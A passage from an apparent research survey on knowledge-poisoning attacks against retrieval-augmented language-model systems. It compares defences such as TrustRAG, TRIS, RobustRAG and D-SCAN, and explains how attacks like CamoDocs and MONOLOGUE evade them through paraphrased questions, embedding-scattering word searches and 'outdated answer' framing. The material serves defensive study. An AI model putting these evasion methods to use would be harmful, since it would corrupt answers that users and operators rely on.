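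They tested it on 1,000 questions per dataset, with ten PoisonedRAG passages planted for each question and five passages retrieved. Across three open-weight readers and three datasets, PoisonedRAG's ASR was between 7% and 12%. Without an attack, the detector lowered accuracy by less than one point on HotpotQA and Natural Questions and by about three points on MS-MARCO. Munir and colleagues use the same signal in one layer of TRIS, which compares the question with the first 20 tokens of each passage. That layer alone cut PoisonedRAG's ASR on Natural Questions from 67% to 4% and took about eight milliseconds per question.

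An attacker can reword the question instead of copying it. To catch this, Jung and colleagues used a second detector, in which the small open-weight model Qwen3-4B checks for the question or a close paraphrase. The figures below are attack success rates on HotpotQA with Llama-3.1-8B as the reader. The first three attacks include a paraphrased question, while CamoDocs, the paper's own attack, leaves the question out.

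| Defence | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG | Planted instruction | CamoDocs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question detection by Qwen3-4B | 8.2% | 6.3% | 8.0% | 72.9% |
| TrustRAG | 8.3% | 27.3% | 8.6% | 29.1% |
| Model-based filter | 62.6% | 72.8% | 33.4% | 71.2% |
| Outlier removal | 61.3% | 51.2% | 46.1% | 76.1% |

Paraphrasing the question made little difference to PoisonedRAG's attack success rate (ASR) here. When the question was copied exactly, the ASR was 7.6% under the simpler question detector, 8.2% under TrustRAG and 60.0% under the model-based filter.

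Question detection works because the attacker's program in PoisonedRAG adds the question to each poisoned text. The writer model plays no part in this step, so a more capable writer would not make the question harder to detect. A low ASR under question detection therefore does not show that the false claims were badly written. The model-based filter, which was much less effective, has to judge the claim itself, so good writing might help an attacker get past it.

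Zou and colleagues instead reworded the user's question before retrieval, so that it would no longer match the poisoned text. This lowered the attack success rate by only 4 to 12 percentage points, because a retriever places two wordings of the same question close together. Looking for passages that copy the question is a much more effective defence.

### Passages that resemble one another

Jung and colleagues describe TrustRAG, a 2025 defence by Zhou and colleagues, as filtering retrieved passages in two steps. It first sorts the passages into two groups by their embeddings and removes any group whose members are unusually alike. It then removes passages that conflict with the reader model's internal knowledge about the question.

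PoisonedRAG's passages are alike partly because all of them have to be close to the same question. Let $x_1,\dots,x_N$ be the embeddings of the poisoned passages, $c$ their average and $q$ the embedding of the question. Jung and colleagues show that

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\lVert x_j-q\rVert^2=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\lVert x_j-c\rVert^2+\lVert c-q\rVert^2$$

The left side is the passages' average squared distance from the question, and the first term on the right is their average squared distance from their centre. The last term cannot be negative, so the second average can never exceed the first. An attacker who wants to scatter the passages therefore has to make them less similar to the question, which makes them less likely to be retrieved.

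A language model that varied its wording more would make the false documents slightly less similar to one another, but Jung and colleagues' experiments suggest that this is not enough to get past TrustRAG. False documents used just as a language model wrote them reached an attack success rate (ASR) of only 8.7% against it.

The number of passages matters more. CorruptRAG reached 30.0% with one passage per question but only 8.3% with ten. A single planted passage has no others to resemble, an advantage that does not show up when one-passage attacks are tested without a defence.

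Outlier removal makes the opposite assumption, that poisoned passages are the unusual ones. It discards the two of the five retrieved passages whose embeddings differ most from the rest. When most of the five are poisoned, the outliers are likely to be genuine, which may be why PoisonedRAG did so well against this defence.

TrustRAG can also remove a lot of genuine evidence. Jung and colleagues tested it on NeoQA without any attack. NeoQA's questions are about news events invented by a language model, so answering them requires the retrieved articles.

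| Dataset | Passages TrustRAG removed | Accuracy with TrustRAG | Accuracy without it | Accuracy without retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeoQA | 91% | 5.8% | 29.1% | 3.3% |
| HotpotQA | 13% | 43.7% | 49.1% | 37.2% |

On NeoQA, a system with TrustRAG did little better than one with no documents. Accuracy stayed between 4% and 13% at every setting of the similarity limit for what counts as a tight group. Even at the most lenient setting, 0.99, TrustRAG removed 64% of the passages. Few groups can be that tight, so the knowledge check probably removed many of the passages. A reader model with no knowledge of an event has no sound basis for rejecting an article about it, and companies often use RAG for documents that were not in any model's training data.

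### Language models as judges

Jung and colleagues used gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an open-weight model trained for safety decisions, as the model-based filter in their comparison. It reads each passage with the question and decides whether the passage is legitimate evidence. It stopped planted instructions more often than false facts. The main comparison doesn't include results without a defence, so it is unclear how far the filter lowered PoisonedRAG's attack success rate.

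Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Bites*, asked four open-weight models to recognise poisoned contexts without training for the task. Each context held five documents, and in half of the contexts PoisonedRAG passages replaced two of the five. They report the *AUC*, the chance that a detector scores a random poisoned context above a random clean one (0.5 is guessing), and an F1 score, which here combines the precision and recall of detection.

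If the models gave plain yes-or-no verdicts, these two scores determine how often each raised an alarm. With $t$ for the share of poisoned contexts flagged and $f$ for the share of clean ones, and equal numbers of both,

$$\mathrm{AUC}=\frac{1+t-f}{2},\qquad F_1=\frac{2t}{1+t+f}$$

Solving for $t$ and $f$ on the dataset 2Wiki gives the last two columns.

| Judge | AUC | F1 | Poisoned contexts flagged | Clean contexts flagged |
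|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.85 | 0.85 | 84% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.73 | 0.70 | 61% | 14% |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.57 | 0.70 | 99% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.54 | 0.68 | 100% | 92% |

Larger judges did not do better. Ren and colleagues suggest that training to follow instructions may make larger models more likely to accept retrieved text as true. That would fit the results for Qwen2.5-14B, which missed many more poisoned contexts than the smaller model in its family, but not those for Qwen3-30B, which apparently rejected almost everything. A different prompt or a cut-off on a graded score might change these results substantially.

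A judge detects poisoning much better when its prompt includes the suspect answer. RAGForensics, which traces an attack after someone has noticed a wrong answer, prompts a language model with that answer. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a rerun in which RAGForensics flagged 85% to 99% of poisoned contexts. Before anyone notices an attack, though, the operator has no such answer to put in the prompt.

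None of these tests varied the model that wrote the poisoned text. A more capable model could support a false claim better, and a weaker one might contradict itself in ways the judge model can detect. But the facts the judge model has learned may matter more, because a clumsy sentence that names the wrong director of a film can still pass as evidence if the judge model hasn't learned the right one.

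### Word density in FilterRAG

A passage written to push one answer to one question tends to repeat the words of both. Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built FilterRAG on this. A small language model first answers the question from each retrieved passage alone. The filter then computes

$$\text{density}=\frac{\text{occurrences in the passage of words matching the question or that answer}}{\text{number of different words in the passage}}$$

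and removes passages with a density of 0.2 or more. Close synonyms count as matches.

The copied question probably supplies much of this signal. If common words count, an eight-word question in a passage with 30 different words adds 0.27, which is enough to exceed the limit. A genuine passage with 70 different words would need 14 matches to reach it. A weak model that rambled past the requested length would lower the density and make its passage harder to detect, while one that kept repeating the answer would raise the density.

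A trained version, ML-FilterRAG, adds three more measurements, including perplexity, and uses a small classifier to detect poisoned texts. The table below shows the ASR, with accuracy in brackets, for black-box PoisonedRAG with GPT-3.5 as the reader.

| Dataset | No attack | Attack, no filter | FilterRAG | ML-FilterRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 8.0% (91.3%) | 94.0% (4.2%) | 8.2% (88.1%) | 9.0% (90.3%) |
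| MS-MARCO | 6.0% (85.9%) | 82.0% (16.0%) | 9.0% (82.0%) | 6.0% (85.1%) |
| Natural Questions | 1.0% (83.1%) | 88.0% (10.8%) | 3.0% (75.6%) | 2.0% (81.1%) |

Both filters bring the attack success rate (ASR) almost back to its level without an attack, so most of the 8% remaining on HotpotQA would be there anyway.

However, the test conditions favour the defence. Edemacu and colleagues set up every question so that the system retrieves two poisoned and two clean passages and gives the reader two of the four. A filter that removes both poisoned passages therefore always leaves two clean ones for the reader. In PoisonedRAG's experiments, all five retrieved passages were often poisoned, and a perfect filter would then have left the reader with nothing unless the system retrieved more.

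Moving the limit of 0.2 by just 0.1 in either direction also made the results worse. On MS-MARCO with GPT-4 as the reader, a limit of 0.1 cut accuracy from 84% to 62% because the filter discarded genuine passages. A limit of 0.3 raised the ASR from 9% to 20%, and a limit of 0.5 raised it to 54%. A modest change in how densely a writer packs its passages could have a similar effect to moving the limit.

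### TRIS and the size of the retrieved set

TRIS, the defence by Munir and colleagues, has two layers besides its check for the copied question. One computes new embeddings for the retrieved passages with a different model, uses them to sort the passages into three groups, and keeps the largest group. The other has a language model answer the question from memory and drops passages that contradict its answer, unless the model is unsure or the passage gives evidence of a genuine update.

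The default configuration relies mainly on grouping and question detection. With 50 passages retrieved per question, it reduced PoisonedRAG's attack success rate from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions, from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA and from 64% to 4% on MS-MARCO. Accuracy was within two percentage points of the unattacked system's on Natural Questions and within six on MS-MARCO, but 16 points lower on HotpotQA.

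When the system retrieved only five passages, the ASR was between 85% and 93%. Munir and colleagues attribute this to the grouping step, which is unreliable with so few passages. It may be explained more by their decision to have TRIS return the unfiltered set, with a warning, when the filters remove every passage. This would happen if all five retrieved passages began with the copied question. With ten passages retrieved, some clean text would survive the filters, and the ASR was back to 3–4%. If the system instead refused to answer when the filters removed everything, it would avoid the attack, but the user would get no answer.

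White-box PoisonedRAG is harder to stop because its word replacements disguise the question. Question detection alone reduced the ASR from 74% to about 71%, while grouping and the memory check together reduced it to 28%.

The memory check depends on what the checking model knows. On ten questions about events after its training, the model made no judgement and kept every passage. The exception for updates could let through more poisoned passages. The check is meant to keep passages that argue convincingly that an answer is out of date, and CorruptRAG and MONOLOGUE both present the correct answer as out of date. A better-written argument could help the attacker here, but Munir and colleagues tested only PoisonedRAG-type passages.

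### Signals inside the reader

An operator who runs an open-weight reader can also monitor how it processes the passages. Ren and colleagues found that when the context was poisoned, Llama-3.1-8B assigned higher probabilities to its answers and the answers varied less from one run to the next, although conflict between true and false passages might be expected to make a reader less certain.

They found a better signal in the model's *attention*, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. For each document they add up the attention it receives while the model writes its answer and divide by the document's length. Scaling these totals to sum to 1 gives a share $w_i$ for each of the $k$ documents, and the entropy

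$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i\log w_i$$

measures how evenly the attention is spread. Five equal shares give 1.61, while one document with 60% and four with 10% each give 1.23. The entropy fell when documents were poisoned, an effect that Ren and colleagues call attention collapse.

The D-SCAN detector feeds such measurements to a linear classifier. Given ten answers to each question, its AUC was 0.93 on 2Wiki, 0.83 on HotpotQA and 0.91 on Musique. With a single answer, its AUC was 0.80 to 0.88. It also detected attacks that had failed to change the answer, though less well than successful ones. RevPRAG, an older method that uses the model's internal activations, had an AUC of 0.71 to 0.75.

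All three datasets consist of questions that need facts from several documents, so the reader model probably spreads its attention when the text is clean. If one genuine document were enough to answer a question, attention might concentrate on that document too, and D-SCAN could raise more false alarms. The experiments do not include such questions. A stronger writer model might make the signal clearer if more convincing passages attract more attention.

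Chen and colleagues' method, TRACE, looks for suspicious words instead of suspicious documents. It measures how strongly each retrieved token affects the reader's probability of starting to give an answer, using the gradient of that probability. It collects the most influential words, keeps those that recur across several documents, and repeats the measurement to confirm them. On Natural Questions and MS-MARCO, the remaining words included part of the attacker's target answer in about 90% of attacks.

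With a balanced setting, the method caught about 88% of PoisonedRAG attacks on average and raised false alarms on 13% of clean questions. Its main difficulty is that genuine documents also agree with one another. In about 40% of the false alarms, the answer it flagged was correct. The false-alarm rate was 39% on 17 questions where at least three genuine passages supported the correct answer.

In every published setting, TRACE counts a word only if it recurs in three or four documents, so an attacker who plants one passage would usually escape it, however weak the model that wrote the passage. Both TRACE and D-SCAN need access to the reader's internals, which a company using a hosted reader does not have.

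### How CamoDocs gets past the filters

CamoDocs avoids the two signs that defences use to detect PoisonedRAG. It leaves out the question and joins each piece of false text to accurate text on the same subject. It then searches for word changes to the accurate part that spread the ten passages' embeddings apart. The search uses a public retriever, so the attacker needs no access to the target's.

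Jung and colleagues added these steps one at a time and measured the ASR against TrustRAG on HotpotQA. Adding accurate text raised the ASR from 8.7% to 10.4%, cutting the texts into pieces raised it to 11.5%, the word search raised it to 28.7%, and a final readability filter raised it to 29.1%. Replacing words at random instead of using the search gave 16.3%. The writer model's prose therefore did much less than the word search to get past TrustRAG, and any attacker with a modest computer and the published code could run that search.

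Results on the other datasets are less impressive. The table compares the two attacks against all seven defences in the study, two of which vote across passages. The reader is Llama-3.1-8B.

| Dataset | Mean ASR, PoisonedRAG | Mean ASR, CamoDocs | Lowest ASR, PoisonedRAG | Lowest ASR, CamoDocs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 43.9% | 60.8% | 7.6% | 29.1% |
| Natural Questions | 41.9% | 31.6% | 6.1% | 9.1% |
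| MS-MARCO | 42.9% | 24.7% | 11.8% | 15.6% |

CamoDocs has a better worst case on all three datasets but a lower average on two of them, because it leaves the question out of its poisoned documents. Compared with a variant that includes the question, CamoDocs' ASR under the model-based filter fell from 62% to 36% on Natural Questions and from 68% to 29% on MS-MARCO. It fell only from 73% to 71% on HotpotQA, where model-written claims are easy to retrieve without the question. An operator who searches for copied questions therefore forces a careful attacker to leave them out, which greatly lowers ASR on some kinds of question.

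On HotpotQA, the CamoDocs attack still worked against newer hosted readers. Its success rate averaged 62% against GPT-5.4-mini and 55% against Claude Haiku 4.5, but fell to 8% when Claude was used with TrustRAG.

The word search also leaves signs of poisoning in the text. Even after the readability filter, the passages had an average perplexity of about 400 under GPT-2, a small older model, which is far higher than ordinary prose. The altered part of the published example is close to nonsense. The seven defences in the main comparison do not include a perplexity check, which might work better against these passages than it did against GPT-4's clean prose.

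### Detectors and unfamiliar writers

A detector tuned on passages written by one model may learn patterns specific to that model. An operator cannot know which model an attacker will use, so it matters whether the detector would also work on passages from other models.

None of the tests described here tunes a detector on one language model's passages and tries it on another's. Zou and colleagues ran their perplexity and duplicate tests only on GPT-4's passages, although they had passages from four other models. Chen and colleagues used PoisonedRAG's published passages, and Ren and colleagues used passages made by the same method for both training and testing.

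Edemacu and colleagues come closest to testing a detector on passages from an unfamiliar model, since their data include passages from two models. They had GPT-4o imitate the original passages, then drew the training and test sets at random from the combined passages. Both sets therefore contain passages from both models, and they seem to share questions too. Each dataset also has its own classifiers. The results show that their detector, ML-FilterRAG, recognises new passages of the same kind, and from the same models, as those it was trained on.

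Each detector's signal allows only a guess at how well it would transfer to other writers. Question detection should work on any passage that contains the question, whoever wrote it. Grouping and TRACE depend mostly on the number of passages and their agreement, so they should also transfer within the same attack design. ML-FilterRAG is the most doubtful, because perplexity and word density both depend on style and length. D-SCAN's classifier might have learned something specific to its training passages, or it might respond to any text that answers the question directly.

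The missing experiment would be small. Researchers could tune each detector on GPT-4's passages for half of the questions, then test it on passages from GPT-4, Vicuna-7B and LLaMA-2-7B for the other half. Distinguishing a detection rate of 90% from one of 80% takes about 200 passages per model at the usual 80% power, and somewhat more if several passages answer the same question.

### Testing against attackers who adapt

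Most of the low ASRs above come from attackers who ignored the defence. An *adaptive attack* is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces, and security researchers generally regard it as the fairer test because attackers can read published defences too. The results for question detection support this view. Question detection kept the ASR of every attack that copied the question below 12%, but CamoDocs reached 75% against it on HotpotQA with Llama-3.1-8B.

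Adapting to a defence can be far easier than building CamoDocs. When Munir and colleagues paraphrased the question in each poisoned passage, an average of 4.97 of the five passages still reached the top 50 on Natural Questions, and the ASR against TRIS without its memory check rose from 3% to 32%. Running that check on every question cut the ASR to 15% and raised accuracy from 43% to 61%, but added 16 to 19 seconds per question. A small model can easily reword a question, so this attacker gained more from knowing about the filter than they plausibly could have from using a larger model to write the passages.

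Question detection is still worth having, because it takes very little compute and stops the many attackers who will run published code without changing it. It need not make things worse when other attackers adapt. In the same experiment, the undefended system had an ASR of 55% with copied questions and 45% with paraphrased ones, so TRIS had the lower ASR in both cases. If a quarter of attackers paraphrased, the average ASR would be about 10% with TRIS and 53% without it.

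That argument supports installing the filter, but not quoting 3% as the system's level of safety. The share of attackers who adapt is unknown and could change quickly once someone adds paraphrasing to a public attack tool. The 32% is the success rate of an attacker who knew only what kind of defence was in place and reworded one sentence. Munir and colleagues also describe attackers who know the second embedding model, or every threshold in the system, but tested neither.

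## Defences that limit what any passage can do

An attacker who knows which sign a filter detects can often remove that sign from the passages. Other defences are meant to limit how much any one poisoned passage can change the answer once it reaches the reader model. Ideally, this limit would hold however well the passage is written, but some defences come closer to that than others. Most of them weaken as the attacker plants more passages.

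### One answer per passage, then a vote

When a reader model sees all the retrieved passages at once, one of them can override the rest. RobustRAG, the defence that Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, prevents this by isolating the passages:

1. The system retrieves $k$ passages, ten by default, and gives them to the reader one at a time.
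2. The reader answers the question from each passage alone, or replies that it doesn't know.
3. The system combines the separate answers into one.

For multiple-choice questions, the last step is a majority vote. Suppose a system retrieves five passages for the question about OpenAI's chief executive, and every poisoned passage makes the reader answer "Tim Cook". The table lists the votes for Altman first, then the votes for Cook. Genuine passages that don't answer the question add no votes.

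| Poisoned passages | All genuine passages name Altman | Two of them do | One does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5–0 | 2–0 | 1–0 |
| 1 | 4–1 | 2–1 | 1–1 |
| 2 | 3–2 | 2–2 | 1–2 |
| 3 | 2–3 | 2–3 | 1–3 |

The table is based on the assumption that every false passage works, so the number of poisoned passages decides each vote, and better writing can't improve the attacker's result in any cell. The first column is optimistic about the defence, though. In the sample of Natural Questions described earlier, most questions had fewer than three relevant passages among the five, so two poisoned passages would often be enough for a tie.

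Writing quality matters when the attacker has just enough passages to win, but additional passages can make up for weaker writing. With three poisoned passages against two genuine votes, all three have to work. The attacker wins 86% of the time if each passage works with probability 0.95, but only 51% of the time if that probability is 0.80. If the attacker fills all five places, one working passage can win as long as the others produce no answer, and the attacker then succeeds more than 99% of the time even at 0.80.

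Free-text answers are harder to count, because two answers can name the same person in different words. RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer, and drops the rare ones. The reader then answers again from the remaining keywords, without the passages. A second version adds up the next-word probabilities from the separate readings and normally picks the word with the highest total. A single passage can add at most 1 to any word's total.

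### What the certificate guarantees

A certificate is a proof, for one question, that no attack within stated limits can make the answer worse than a certain level. Xiang and colleagues allow the attacker to insert up to $k'$ passages with any content at any rank, and to know every detail of the system. The inserted passages push out the $k'$ lowest-ranked genuine ones, so the proof uses only the $k-k'$ that remain. Let $a$ be the number of these that support the leading answer and $b$ the number that support the runner-up. The attacker can give the runner-up at most $k'$ extra votes, so the result cannot change if

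$$a-b>k'$$

With five passages, two votes for Altman and none for anyone else are enough if $k'=1$. If $k'=2$, all three remaining passages must name him. For free-text answers, the proof involves finding which keywords an attacker could add or keep out, then running the reader on every possible combination.

Certified accuracy is the share of test questions for which even the worst possible answer is correct. The results below are for the keyword version with ten passages, one of them poisoned. RealtimeQA is a set of questions about current events. Each row covers 100 questions.

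| Reader and dataset | Accuracy without attack, ordinary RAG | Without attack, RobustRAG | Certified, RobustRAG | Under PoisonedRAG, ordinary RAG | Under PoisonedRAG, RobustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, RealtimeQA | 69% | 71% | 38% | 16% | 72% |
| Llama-2-7B, RealtimeQA | 61% | 64% | 34% | 9% | 64% |
| Llama-2-7B, Natural Questions | 57% | 56% | 31% | 33% | 55% |

With the RobustRAG defence, Mistral-7B answered 71 of 100 RealtimeQA questions correctly when there was no attack. For 38 of those 71, there is a proof that no single inserted passage, whichever model or person wrote it, could have removed the correct answer from the response. The proof failed for the other 33, but that does not show that an attack on them would succeed. PoisonedRAG's actual passages did not reduce accuracy.

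The guarantee has three limits. An answer counts as correct if the reference answer appears anywhere in it, so a certified response could also mention the false answer. The proof requires clean passages and the known correct answer, so an operator can measure certified accuracy on a test set but can't certify the answer to a new question. The guarantee covers only the stated number of poisoned passages. Certified accuracy falls to zero when five of the ten passages are poisoned, and five is the number PoisonedRAG uses by default.

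### What isolation costs

RobustRAG reduced accuracy only slightly on short answers in the original tests, but more on longer ones. When Mistral-7B wrote short biographies, the average score given by a judge model fell from 78 to 65 with the keyword version and to 71 with the more accurate setting of the probability version. Putting several passages in each group recovers some accuracy, but one poisoned passage then corrupts a larger share of the separate answers.

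Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found a less consistent pattern when they reran RobustRAG for *PRA-RAG*, a paper about a rival defence. Without an attack, RobustRAG slightly improved accuracy on all three datasets when Mistral-7B was the reader, but lowered it by 11 to 19 points with Vicuna-7B. Isolating passages could also reduce accuracy on questions that require facts from several passages, since the reader processes each passage separately. Xiang and colleagues leave such questions to future work.

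Reading ten passages separately takes less than ten times as long as reading them together, because each prompt is short. RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG in the original tests. It took about 26 seconds per question in Tan and colleagues' tests, compared with six for their own method.

### Whether the argument still matters under isolation

The one-passage attacks described earlier, including those in *Practical Poisoning Attacks*, differ mainly in how the passage argues for the false answer, so comparing them can show whether isolating passages makes the argument irrelevant. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* replayed five such attacks against a defence modelled on RobustRAG, with Llama-3.1-8B as the reader. Without the defence, average ASR over three datasets ranged from 27% for PoisonedRAG to 68% for MONOLOGUE. With it, ASR ranged from 23% for PoisonedRAG to 37% for CorruptRAG-AK.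 The gap between the best and worst attacks shrank from 41 points to 14, so the argument still had an effect, but a much smaller one.

These rates are also well above the 15% or less that Xiang and colleagues measured. Their system retrieved ten pages through Google Search, while the replay retrieved five passages from a fixed corpus, so fewer genuine passages in the replay may have contained the answer. The keyword threshold could also contribute. By default, the defence keeps a keyword if it appears in at least three answers or in a fifth of them, whichever is fewer. When only five passages produce answers, the threshold is one answer, so the defence keeps every keyword from a single poisoned passage. The reader must then choose between the true and false names, much as in ordinary RAG.

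### Later methods and their assumptions

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also starts with a separate answer from each passage, but uses the answers to choose which passages to keep. A second model checks each pair of answers for contradictions. The system then finds the largest group of passages whose answers don't contradict one another. If two groups are the same size, it chooses the one with higher-ranked passages. The reader receives the full text of only the chosen passages, which preserves information that a keyword count would lose.

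If the contradiction checker never made a mistake, this method would keep exactly the genuine passages whenever they were in the majority. With an imperfect checker, the theorem requires that at most a fifth of the passages be poisoned. It then says that the chance of choosing any poisoned passage shrinks exponentially as $k$ grows, provided that $k$ is large enough and two error rates stay low. The first, $\epsilon_1$, is the chance that the checker sees a contradiction between two genuine answers. With $m$ genuine passages, it must satisfy

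$$\epsilon_1<\frac{\mu}{m},\qquad 0<\mu<\tfrac12$$

With ten passages, two of them poisoned, $\epsilon_1$ must be below 6.25%. With twenty passages, four of them poisoned, it must be below about 3%, so the requirement becomes stricter as the system retrieves more. The checker that Shen and colleagues use is about 91% accurate on an ordinary benchmark. This accuracy gives little assurance that the checker meets the requirement, but it doesn't prove that the checker fails, because many of its errors on the benchmark may not involve false contradictions.

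The second error rate is the chance of missing a contradiction between a genuine answer and a poisoned one, and the way the poisoned passage is written can affect it. Shen and colleagues allow a higher rate here because attackers may craft text to confuse the checker. "Tim Cook" plainly contradicts "Sam Altman", whoever wrote the passage. But a passage like MONOLOGUE's, which acknowledges the old answer and reports a change, might produce an answer that the checker classifies as compatible with both the old answer and the new one.

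Preferring higher-ranked passages helps if rank is hard to manipulate. Shen and colleagues argue that rank is hard to manipulate on the web, where search engines have fought manipulation for over two decades. Xiang and colleagues assume an attacker can control rank. Their assumption fits a corpus searched by embeddings better, because MONOLOGUE's single passage usually ranked first or second. In such a corpus, a rule that favours high ranks would favour the attacker in a tie.

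PRA-RAG, a method by Tan and colleagues, retrieves eight passages, forms all 56 possible groups of three, and picks the group closest to most of the others in embedding space. It then gives the reader a weighted average of that group's embeddings instead of the text. Across two seven-billion-parameter readers and three datasets, PRA-RAG lowered PoisonedRAG's average attack success rate from 39% to 1%. Its accuracy was about 55% with or without an attack, compared with 62% for ordinary RAG without an attack.

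The method relies on most groups being clean. With one poisoned passage among the eight, 35 of the 56 groups are clean, but with two, only 20 are. The tests poisoned 20% of the retrieved passages, which is 1.6 out of eight, so they met this condition only if this was rounded down to one.

PRA-RAG's certificate is also much weaker than RobustRAG's. It limits the angle by which an attack can move the combined embedding, but does not guarantee that the answer stays correct. Average limits under attack ranged from about 48 to 134 degrees. Embeddings of unrelated texts are rarely more than about 90 degrees apart, so the larger limits rule out very little. A genuine passage with one name changed would barely move the embedding, and making that change takes no writing skill.

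### More passages and reworded questions

Retrieving more passages is a simpler way to reduce the influence of each one. Zou and colleagues kept the number of poisoned passages at five and raised $k$ to 50, so poisoned text made up at most a tenth of the context. PoisonedRAG's ASR on HotpotQA was still 41%. Munir and colleagues measured 87% on the same dataset with the same numbers of planted and retrieved passages, so the protection varies greatly between systems. An attacker can also plant 50 passages instead of five for about 12 cents more, at the prices assumed earlier.

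Dilution doesn't make the argument irrelevant either, since CorruptRAG's fixed text still worked on most questions after researchers had added five correct passages.

Rewording the user's question before retrieval can make a poisoned passage less likely to be retrieved, but it doesn't make the passage's claim less convincing once retrieved. This defence lowered PoisonedRAG's attack success rate on Natural Questions from 0.97 to 0.87.

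*Logic Hijacking of RAG* tested a different defence, which rewrites the retrieved passages. It cut the average attack success rate (ASR) of planted instructions from 51% to 36%, but MONOLOGUE's ASR only fell from 68% to 60%, and AuthChain's stayed at 51%. A faithful rewrite keeps the false claim, and it may help an attacker with a weak model, since the operator's model would tidy up clumsy prose.

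### Combining keyword and embedding retrieval

A retriever can require passages to match a question in two ways. Thornton combined an embedding score $\hat v$ with a score from BM25, a standard formula that rewards shared words, especially rare ones. After scaling both to run from 0 to 1, the retriever ranks a document $d$ for a question $q$ by

$$\text{score}(q,d)=\alpha\,\hat v(q,d)+(1-\alpha)\,\hat b(q,d)$$

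where $\hat b$ is the scaled BM25 score. This is the keyword matching that stopped every attack tuned only to embeddings, and it did so at all three weights tested. Thornton's explanation is that the tuning brings a document's embedding close to the question's without giving it the question's exact words. Adding keywords to the finished documents didn't help the attacker in any of 25 variants.

Tuning the documents for both scores from the start did, though the share that also stayed hidden from ordinary questions depended on the weight:

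| Weight on embeddings ($\alpha$) | Tuned to embeddings only | Tuned to both scores, retrieved | Tuned to both scores, retrieved and hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0% | 100% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 100% | 36% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 100% | 44% |

Thornton recommends a weight of 0.5 or less, although 0.7 stopped the simpler attack just as well and limited the stronger one more. Thornton tested the stronger attack on a sample of 2,000 documents and the simpler one on a corpus of 67,941, so the comparison is imperfect. Thornton also didn't measure how the weights affect retrieval for ordinary users.

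Combined retrieval probably does little against black-box PoisonedRAG, because its passages contain the whole question and so match it on keywords too. In *Logic Hijacking of RAG*, PoisonedRAG's average ASR was about 27% and MONOLOGUE's about 68%, whether the retriever used only BM25 or only embeddings. A passage that ranks highly on both scores will also rank highly on their sum. The defence therefore works against a particular way of getting passages retrieved, regardless of which model wrote the false claim.

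### Readers that weigh passages against memory

AstuteRAG has the reader compare the retrieved passages with what it learned in training and resolve conflicts between them before answering. InstructRAG teaches the reader, through training or worked examples, to explain which retrieved passages are useful before it answers. Neither method puts a fixed limit on what a passage can do. The reader still has to judge the argument, so a more persuasive writer may gain an advantage.

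The one-passage attacks support this. The figures are average ASR over three datasets, from *Logic Hijacking of RAG*, with Llama-3.1-8B as the reader.

| Attack | No defence | InstructRAG | AstuteRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONOLOGUE | 68% | 65% | 32% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 58% | 51% | 32% |
| AuthChain | 51% | 51% | 17% |
| Planted instruction | 51% | 45% | 29% |
| PoisonedRAG | 27% | 24% | 11% |

InstructRAG had little effect on attack success rates. AstuteRAG roughly halved most of them, but MONOLOGUE still succeeded about three times as often as PoisonedRAG, a slightly larger ratio than without a defence. AuthChain's success rate fell by two-thirds, more than MONOLOGUE's or CorruptRAG-AK's. Those two attacks present the correct answer as out of date, which explains to the reader model why the passage contradicts its memory, while AuthChain appeals to authority without explaining the contradiction.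 The experiment compares arguments rather than writer models, so it doesn't establish how much more often the same argument would succeed if a larger model wrote it.

Relying on memory also lowers accuracy. In Tan and colleagues' tests with two seven-billion-parameter readers, average accuracy without an attack fell from 62% to 50% with AstuteRAG and to 39% with InstructRAG. Under PoisonedRAG, InstructRAG lowered the ASR from 39% to 16%, but accuracy also fell, from 28% to 21%. Larger readers might do better, but not on subjects outside their training.

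### Control over what enters the corpus

Restrictions on who can add text take effect before retrieval and don't depend on how the text is written. Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026) show how much an attacker can gain from write access in *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework*. They attacked a system that directs military drones and ground robots. For each command, it retrieves three of 60 policy rules, and a language model uses them to assign tasks. The attacker could add rules and knew which model computed the embeddings, but didn't know what commands the operators would give.

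One added rule reached the model's context for 17 of 20 test commands (85%), compared with about 5% if the system had picked rules at random. The rule used vocabulary common to many kinds of command, which placed it near the middle of the expected questions. A small model or a person could write such a rule. With five added rules, an average of 2.65 of the three rules retrieved were poisoned.

The 85% measures how often the rule was retrieved, not how often it changed a decision. With 20 commands, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 64% to 95%. A rulebook of 60 entries on one subject is far easier to cover than a corpus of millions, but small, authoritative collections are common inside companies, and readers have good reason to trust them.

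Small rulebooks are the easiest sources to protect. Solanki and colleagues identified poisoned rules in their evaluation by checking whether each retrieved rule appeared in the clean rulebook. An operator who keeps an approved copy could run the same check in normal use, and better writing would not help an attacker get past it. A reviewer might still accept a plausible false rule into the approved copy, but reviewing 60 rules by hand is realistic, unlike reviewing millions of web pages.

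For larger collections, operators can limit each source's influence instead of approving each passage. If the system in the voting example accepted at most one passage per source, an attacker would need three sources to outvote two genuine passages. The cap depends on the operator's ability to tell sources apart. Liu and colleagues bought 13 posts for $14, so an attacker could cheaply make one claim appear to come from several publishers. Weighting votes by a source's reputation makes new accounts less useful to an attacker, but gives more influence to anyone who takes over a trusted one.

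*Logic Hijacking of RAG* recommends requiring several sources before a system replaces an established fact, and using cryptographic signatures to verify where a document came from. An employee with permission to edit could still sign a false passage, but the signature would identify whose other contributions to check.

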